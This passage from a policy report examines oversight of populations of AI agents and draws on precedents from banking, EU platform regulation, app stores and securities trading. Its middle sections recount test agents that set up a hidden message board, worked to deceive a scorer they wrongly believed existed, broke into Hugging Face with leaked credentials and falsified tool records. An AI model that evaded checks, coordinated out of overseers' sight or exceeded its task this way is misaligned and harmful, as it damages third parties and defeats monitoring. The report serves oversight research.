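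Cooperation among Moltbook's agents was also weak. *Molt Dynamics* (Yee and Sharma, 2026) studied how the agents coordinate and take on different roles, and found that cooperative tasks succeeded 6.7% of the time, according to *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026). Ruan also notes that only about 90,700 of the 770,000 registered agents were active. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often one agent working alone would have completed the same tasks.

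Moltbook also shows how agents with different owners can share a weakness. Agents set up for the site fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts halved after the site redesigned the checklist in March. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step on the checklist. Someone who tampered with the checklist could influence agents belonging to thousands of owners within half an hour. An overseer could also use that one checklist to correct them.

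### How far people steered the agents

Humans may have written or prompted many of the posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure this from the timing of 226,938 posts over 14 days. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and human prompting should make those intervals less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals by their mean. Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human influence. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral themes Li traced, which included claims of consciousness, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

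However, timing is an unreliable sign of whether a person was involved. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time. Its score would be √(1 − 1/4), or about 0.87, which Li would class as unclear even though the agent acted alone. An outage could push the score above 1. A person could also write posts and have a program publish them on schedule.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown that reset every agent's login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, which is consistent with people running them closely. But an attentive owner can restart an agent quickly without writing its posts. The 54.8% figure therefore supports the claim that human involvement was common, but is weaker evidence of how common it was. Because people may have been involved, neither the warnings nor the failed cooperation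 on Moltbook can safely be treated as the behaviour of agents acting on their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents cooperated much more effectively in July 2026, when about 700 of them in a test inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reconstructs what they did.

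In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there in the names of folders it created. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

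The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings without breaking into anything, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject any string they had obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't installed such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings. Instead, one agent gave others hundreds of assignments, many of them aimed at deceiving the nonexistent check. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

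The attack grew out of this work. The agents looked on Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one found working login credentials on the public internet and shared them. The next day, it got Hugging Face's servers to reveal data they should have protected. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds switched to the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

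METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even given a long time. But its investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also found falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly small tests of the method. A monitor that relied on such records could miss an agent's real actions.

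### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the software store to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the store unavailable, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

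Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July, a new alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff investigating it found stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, nine days after the attack had begun in earnest, the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident.

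OpenAI's monitoring had therefore detected parts of the problem. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand how much the messages mattered. More alerts would not have helped much unless someone had connected the existing ones.

Not all of these agents would have passed inspection individually. In their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later ran the monitor from its commercial products on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions, so ordinary controls on each agent could have prevented much of the harm. But a test of one properly isolated agent would not have shown how readily it would join hundreds of others.

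### From one laboratory to many owners

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The attack itself may be an outlier, but agents have improvised communication more than once. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on web research tasks from May made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German-language programming wiki. The agents used more than 3,700 self-chosen names and shared answers and ways around their restrictions. METR adds that agents from other companies have used improvised message boards.

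Simon compares the agents to people in a disaster who turn to whatever channel still works when the phones fail. He accepts that shared training or similar instructions could also explain the pattern. Both of his cases involve one company's agents, so they don't show that agents in general behave this way.

The Hugging Face case shows that agents can coordinate through an ordinary service with only the permission they need to install software. It is weak evidence of how often agents with separate owners would do so. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, which OpenAI had partly trained while an earlier message board was available. The agents were taking the same test, and many faced the same obstacle. A million agents with different owners would have different goals and would often compete.

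Some agents could still share an obstacle. If an airline blocked 10,000 booking assistants that ran on the same model, each would have a reason to look for a way around the block, and a method that one posted publicly would help the others. The contrast with Moltbook suggests that a shared goal matters, although the models and instructions also differed.

The biggest difference between agents with one owner and agents with many may be in the response. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 message-board repositories within hours and blocked the test from running. It could give METR nearly all the relevant transcripts because it held them. If the same 700 agents had belonged to 700 people, investigators would have had to find each owner and ask for the records, and nobody could have stopped all the agents at once.

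### Watching the population

An overseer who wants to catch such behaviour needs information about groups of agents. One tool is an interaction graph, which shows each agent as a point and each message or payment as a line between two points. Analysts could look for a sudden cluster of new lines, or for one agent that sends instructions to hundreds of others. This would have been easy in the ExploitGym test, because the agents were supposed to have no contact, so any line was a reason to investigate. In an open market, most contact is legitimate, and the same pattern might come from a fraud or from many agents contacting a popular hotel.

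Risk indicators require less detail. An overseer could track how many agents depend on each model, or whether failures come in bunches. If failures are rare and independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the daily number of failures should be about equal to the average. In the earlier example with one shared model, it would be about 10,000 times the average. The overseer can calculate this from daily totals, without names or messages. But a bad day comes only once in 100 days on average, so a month of data has about a 26% chance of including one, and the indicator could look reassuring until the first one happens.

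Shared incident reports could reveal harm spread thinly across many firms. If 10,000 small firms each see one strange refund on the same afternoon, none may think it worth investigating. A common database that recorded the time, the model version and the tool involved could show that the refunds have the same cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 incidents so far, but they involve agents from major developers, so they reveal little about agents from small developers.

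No single organisation holds all the data that such monitoring needs:

| Possible holder | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Similar failures across services that use its model | Agents on other models, and many results in the real world |
| Platform or shop | Agents that meet on its site | What they do elsewhere |
| Payment company | Sudden flows of money | Messages and free services |
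| Public incident office | Reports from many companies | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |

A public body could combine the data, but a full interaction graph would show whom millions of people deal with, which raises the same privacy problem as a register of agents' owners. It would be safer for each holder to keep its own records and share only totals. Totals should be enough to detect a fault in a model that many agents share. They would probably not reveal a secret message board, because finding one requires knowing which agents are in contact.

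### Harms that trace to one agent

Sceptics can reply that most known harm still comes from single agents. One coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, and one research agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Better permissions and monitors for individual agents would address such cases now, and OpenAI's review suggests they would have limited the Hugging Face attack too. A small firm that hasn't restricted its agent's access should do that before it considers interaction graphs.

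Known cases of harm are a biased sample, because harm from a single agent is easier to notice and explain than harm from several agents together. When one agent deletes a database, the victim is obvious. If pricing agents keep hotel rooms 5% too expensive, no guest has an incident to report, and each hotel's records show only a normal price. A count of past incidents would therefore understate this kind of harm even if it were common.

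Mapping how AI agents interact across the whole economy would be expensive and intrusive, and there is little evidence yet that it would prevent much harm. A model provider could, at less expense, check whether failures across its customers' services cluster by using totals those customers report, without reading anyone's messages.

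## What mass oversight of banks, platforms, app stores and securities trading has achieved

Governments and companies already oversee several activities that involve millions of people, and supporters of all five views on agents can borrow from their methods. Banks screen their customers much as model providers might screen developers. US stock markets keep linked records like those that supporters of agent identities want. App stores check apps before sale and restrict what each one can access on a phone. EU law lets people challenge a platform that has treated them wrongly.

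| | US banking | Online platforms in the EU | App stores | US securities trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under watch | Bank customers | People who post, sell or advertise | App developers | Investors and brokers |
| Who checks first | Banks and other financial firms | The platforms | Apple and Google | Brokers and exchanges |
| Who checks the checkers | The Treasury and bank supervisors | The European Commission and national regulators | Mostly the companies themselves | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
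| Who pays | The financial firms | The platforms | The stores, out of developers' fees and commissions | Exchanges and brokers |
| What goes on record | Suspicious activity and large cash transactions | The reason for each restriction | Submissions, rejections and removals | Every order, change, cancellation and trade |

### Banks that report on their customers

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime or can find no lawful purpose for them. It must also report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, about 335,000 institutions and other filers send reports. That year they filed 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million of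 large cash transactions.

Bank staff dismiss most alerts without reporting them to the government. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, found that the participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. These banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. If both ratios held everywhere, investigators asked about one alert in 625. But investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the 4% probably understates how often the reports help.

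FinCEN's figures suggest that reports help with existing cases much more often than they start new ones. Of the investigations that the US tax service's criminal branch opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7% began with a report under the act, while 88.6% had at least one report about the main suspect.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) argues that if reports mostly help after investigators suspect someone, investigators should get a warrant for the records instead. The comparison in his title is too harsh because it counts only the tax service's investigations, and most of the 28.7 million reports are routine cash reports. His 275 also seems to leave out cases that began with a cash report. Including them would bring the total to about 308, by his own estimate of the tax service's caseload. His complaint that the government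 publishes too little to judge the system is better supported. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department's first annual statistics on the reports omitted data from two agencies that track some uses of them.

Investigators can also leave the records with the banks and ask for what they need, which avoids the need for a central file on every customer. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN passed on 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects through a network of about 13,900 institutions, which reported 64,259 matches.

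Acting quickly on victims' complaints also recovers some of their money. In the same year, FinCEN's recovery programme for victims of online fraud received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million.

The rule requiring cash reports collects too much. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to look at about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The $10,000 threshold, set in 1972, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014.

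After more than 50 years of bank oversight, FinCEN (2026) has proposed to judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes as a whole, by their effectiveness instead of mere technical compliance. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction and that a programme can be effective even if it misses some minor ones.

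### Billions of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons whenever they restrict a post, a product or an account, and to send a copy to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion such statements from the previous six months, or about 21 million a day, from 367 platforms. Software alone made 43% of the decisions.

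Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), users can appeal a platform's moderation decisions for free. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the law took effect, with a higher share in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports and finds that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million appeals with a known outcome. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5%.

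These percentages don't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people appeal only a small share of them. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in that half-year. That equals about 2.8% of the 259 million restrictions that its transparency report says it imposed on its own initiative for rule violations, or 4.2% of the 169 million listed in the public database for the same period. Both figures are rough, since some complaints concern older decisions or refusals to remove something. The true error rate may also be higher. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cites the legal scholar Schwemer, who points out that complaints understate error because many people never appeal a wrong decision.

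*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found the mismatch between TikTok's two totals by comparing eight large platforms' reports with their entries in the database. Some gaps were much wider. YouTube reported about 30 million restrictions it had imposed on users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained 170,000. X typically took 31 days to submit a statement. It also marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it had made them almost instantly.

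Even a correctly reported number can mislead. YouTube said its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, which would mean it missed nearly everything that broke the rules. Both figures can be true if about 1% of the content breaks the rules, because a system that flags almost nothing is then right about 99% of the time. The recall figure may also be a reporting mistake, but even then a regulator who looked only at accuracy would have learned very little.

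Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, which may partly reflect rulings made by default. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that it often rules for the user because the platform hasn't sent the disputed content. Some users who won this way may have deserved to lose, and the centre says others are frustrated that the process has fallen short of their expectations.

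### App review and the GPT Store

Apple and Google check apps before they appear in their stores. In 2024, Apple reviewed about 7.8 million submissions, including updates, and rejected about a quarter of them. That year, Google blocked 2.36 million apps that broke its rules and banned 158,000 developer accounts. Developers help pay for this through registration fees ($99 a year at Apple, $25 once at Google) and commissions on sales.

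The rejections show that review stops a lot of bad or unfinished software, but not how much gets through. The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store in 2021 and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. The scam apps were prominent and made money for Apple, so the company had ample opportunity to notice them.

OpenAI's GPT Store is the closest precedent for agent services. It opened in January 2024 to distribute custom versions of ChatGPT, each with its own instructions and sometimes with files or connections to outside services. Agent services are built from the same components, although most custom GPTs mainly answer questions. OpenAI reviewed custom GPTs before listing them.

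Two studies from 2025 differ widely on how well that review worked. In *GPTracker*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 755,297 custom GPTs over eight months. They used a language model to score the GPTs for signs of misuse, had people check the results, and confirmed 2,051 that served forbidden purposes, about one in 370. Some builders got past the review by leaving the purpose out of the description or moving the forbidden part to an outside service.

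In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, David Rodriguez and colleagues tested 782 custom GPTs built for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They sent each one requests designed to make it break OpenAI's rules, and 58.7% showed signs of doing so. Popular GPTs were no more compliant than obscure ones.

The results differ mainly because Shen and colleagues looked for products built to break the rules, while Rodriguez and colleagues looked for products that would break the rules if a user pushed them to. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose areas where they were likely to find such products. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how many agents cause harm.

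Rodriguez and colleagues also found that most of the violations came from the underlying model, not from the builders' instructions. OpenAI could have carefully reviewed every custom GPT without fixing most of the problem, whereas one change to the model might have fixed thousands of custom GPTs. This supports overseeing agents through the companies that make the models, but mainly for chatbots with few tools. If an agent harms someone because its developer gave it access to a bank account, changing the model may not help much.

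### A record of every trade

Regulators took almost five months to explain the 2010 flash crash, partly because no single record combined orders from different brokers and exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It now takes in several hundred billion records on an ordinary trading day. That is far more than the billion actions a day in the earlier agent example, so volume alone does not make a central log of agent actions impossible.

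The records are useful because they are uniform. An order has a price, a quantity, a time and a small number of possible outcomes, and each broker reports these in the same format. Even so, the original plan allowed brokers an initial error rate of up to 5%. At 400 billion records a day, a 1% error rate would mean four billion faulty records.

The system costs far more than officials projected when they approved the plan in 2016. Its budget for 2025 was about $250 million. The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third to the exchanges, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers, and let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court set the formula aside in July 2025, partly because the SEC had relied on outdated cost estimates.

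Critics also object that the government collects a record of everyone's trades without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and investors sued over this in 2024. In February 2025 the SEC told brokers they no longer had to supply individuals' names, addresses and years of birth. Each customer still has a single code across all brokers, so a regulator can follow one person's trading across the market and then ask a broker for the name. This arrangement resembles China's division of agent records between two agencies, except that private firms hold the names.

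There seems to be no official count of the cases that began with the audit trail. Its supporters can reasonably say that it makes crashes and suspected manipulation much quicker to investigate, but its results are even harder to judge than those of bank reports.

### Judging the system instead of each decision

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the law professor Evelyn Douek criticises the common picture of moderation as a kind of court that judges posts one at a time and corrects its mistakes on appeal. A platform that makes millions of decisions a day will always make many mistakes. If it catches more abuse, it will also remove more innocent posts, so the important decision is which mistakes to accept. The platform makes that decision when it writes its rules, designs its software and hires its staff, before anyone appeals.

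Appeals are also a poor guide to the system, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. A successful appeal restores one post and may leave the faulty rule in place. Douek therefore proposes that regulators examine how platforms make decisions in bulk. Platforms would publish moderation plans, keep records of how they made decisions and submit to audits. They would also separate the people who enforce the rules from those who manage the company's commercial and political interests.

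SHEIN's figures illustrate her argument. The retailer reversed 93.5% of the decisions that its users contested, so the process that flags products is probably faulty, and reviewing complaints one by one will not fix it.

A low average error rate does not help the person harmed by a mistake. If a platform wrongly closes a toy seller's account in December, the seller loses the Christmas sales and wants the account back, even if the platform is well within its target for errors.

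A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about him, so he can't contest it. According to the National Law Review's *SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communication*, US agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks may discuss the underlying facts and say that an account closure may relate to suspected fraud. Banks still must not reveal the report itself. This secrecy protects investigations, but an innocent customer may never find out what the bank told the government.

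It should be possible to measure the system and still hear individual complaints, as the DSA tries to do. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) notes that the law forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. If a person spent two minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints, the work would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 1,500 people for half a year, which the largest platforms can pay for between them. Reviewing complaints takes less work than reviewing all decisions because the people affected have already picked out the decisions they think are wrong.

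Some people also abuse the right to complain. Maynard found that the largest platforms suspended users about 1.65 million times in half a year for clearly unfounded complaints, with nearly all of the suspensions at YouTube. These suspensions may have blocked some valid later complaints.

For agents, the strength of the remedy could depend on how much is at stake. A developer whose whole service loses access to a model should be able to put her case to a person. A single refused action probably doesn't need a hearing, because the agent can often find another way to do the task. Douek's approach seems right for those refusals, provided someone outside the company checks the error rate.

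### What carries over to agents

All four systems reach millions of parties by putting duties on a smaller number of intermediaries. FinCEN can penalise a bank without dealing with the bank's customers, and in fiscal year 2025 it imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three institutions. Model providers, hosting firms and payment companies could be similar intermediaries for agents. However, a bank that loses its licence can't easily carry on, whereas a developer who loses one model provider can often switch to another or run an open-weight model at home.

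Regulators could also place stricter duties on larger agent services, if they can measure size. The DSA reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube claimed 47 million in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Counting an agent service's users could be at least as hard, so revenue or the amount of money an agent handles might be a better measure.

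Random sampling is the easiest method to transfer to AI agents, and it would reduce the reliance on companies' own figures, which makes the DSA data hard to interpret. An outside auditor could draw 2,000 blocked agent actions at random from a provider's records and have specialists judge them again. The auditor would need a separate sample of allowed actions to estimate how many the provider should have blocked.

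### Where agents differ

All of these precedents are weaker guides to overseeing AI agents, because replacing a blocked agent often costs nothing. A person needs identity documents to open a bank account or trade shares, and a banned app developer loses at least a registration fee and any customers the app had. A bank-style system would therefore work best where agents use accounts that already belong to a verified person.

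Agents also change in ways that app stores face less often. An ordinary app's code mostly stays the same until the developer submits an update, which the store can review. An agent's behaviour can change overnight when the model provider releases a new version, even if the developer has changed nothing. Reviewing agents again after every model update would multiply the work. It might take less work for the provider to run a fixed set of tests on a sample of its customers' services before each update and warn the developers whose agents behave differently.

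The largest gap in oversight is probably between sectors. A bank's compliance staff know what money laundering tends to look like, and staff at an exchange know what an order is. But a single AI agent may sell shares, reply to a doctor and apply for a job in one afternoon. No common format exists for recording these acts, and no single authority knows enough to judge them all. Financial, medical and employment regulators could each watch the part they understand, but a fraud that spanned all three sectors might look normal to each of them.

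### Which institutions the precedents support

Experience in banking strongly supports requiring payment companies to verify who stands behind an agent, keep records and answer specific questions from investigators. It also supports creating a quick way to freeze stolen money, but not making every provider report anything suspicious. Firms penalized for missing a report but not for filing a useless one will report too much, and a central office would fill up with alerts about shopping agents behaving oddly.

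The DSA's record gives moderate support for requiring model providers to explain why they have cut off a developer and to hear the developer's complaint. The Commission says that 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than the law, and the same would probably be true of model providers. The case for copying the DSA's public database is weaker. If well-resourced platforms can't make two reports of the same decisions agree, regulators would learn little from billions of entries about agents without independent audits.

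Experience with app review supports basic checks in large agent marketplaces, where a store can refuse products with obviously fraudulent purposes. It is only weak evidence that a review at entry, whether by a store or a private certifier, can predict how an agent will behave later. The GPT Store studies provide stronger support for testing the underlying model.

The Consolidated Audit Trail shows that regulators can collect an enormous number of records about one standardised activity, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A similar record of agents' payments might be feasible, with customers' names held only by their banks. But the audit trail is almost no evidence that regulators could log everything agents do, because most of what agents do has no standard form and many agents have no broker to report it.
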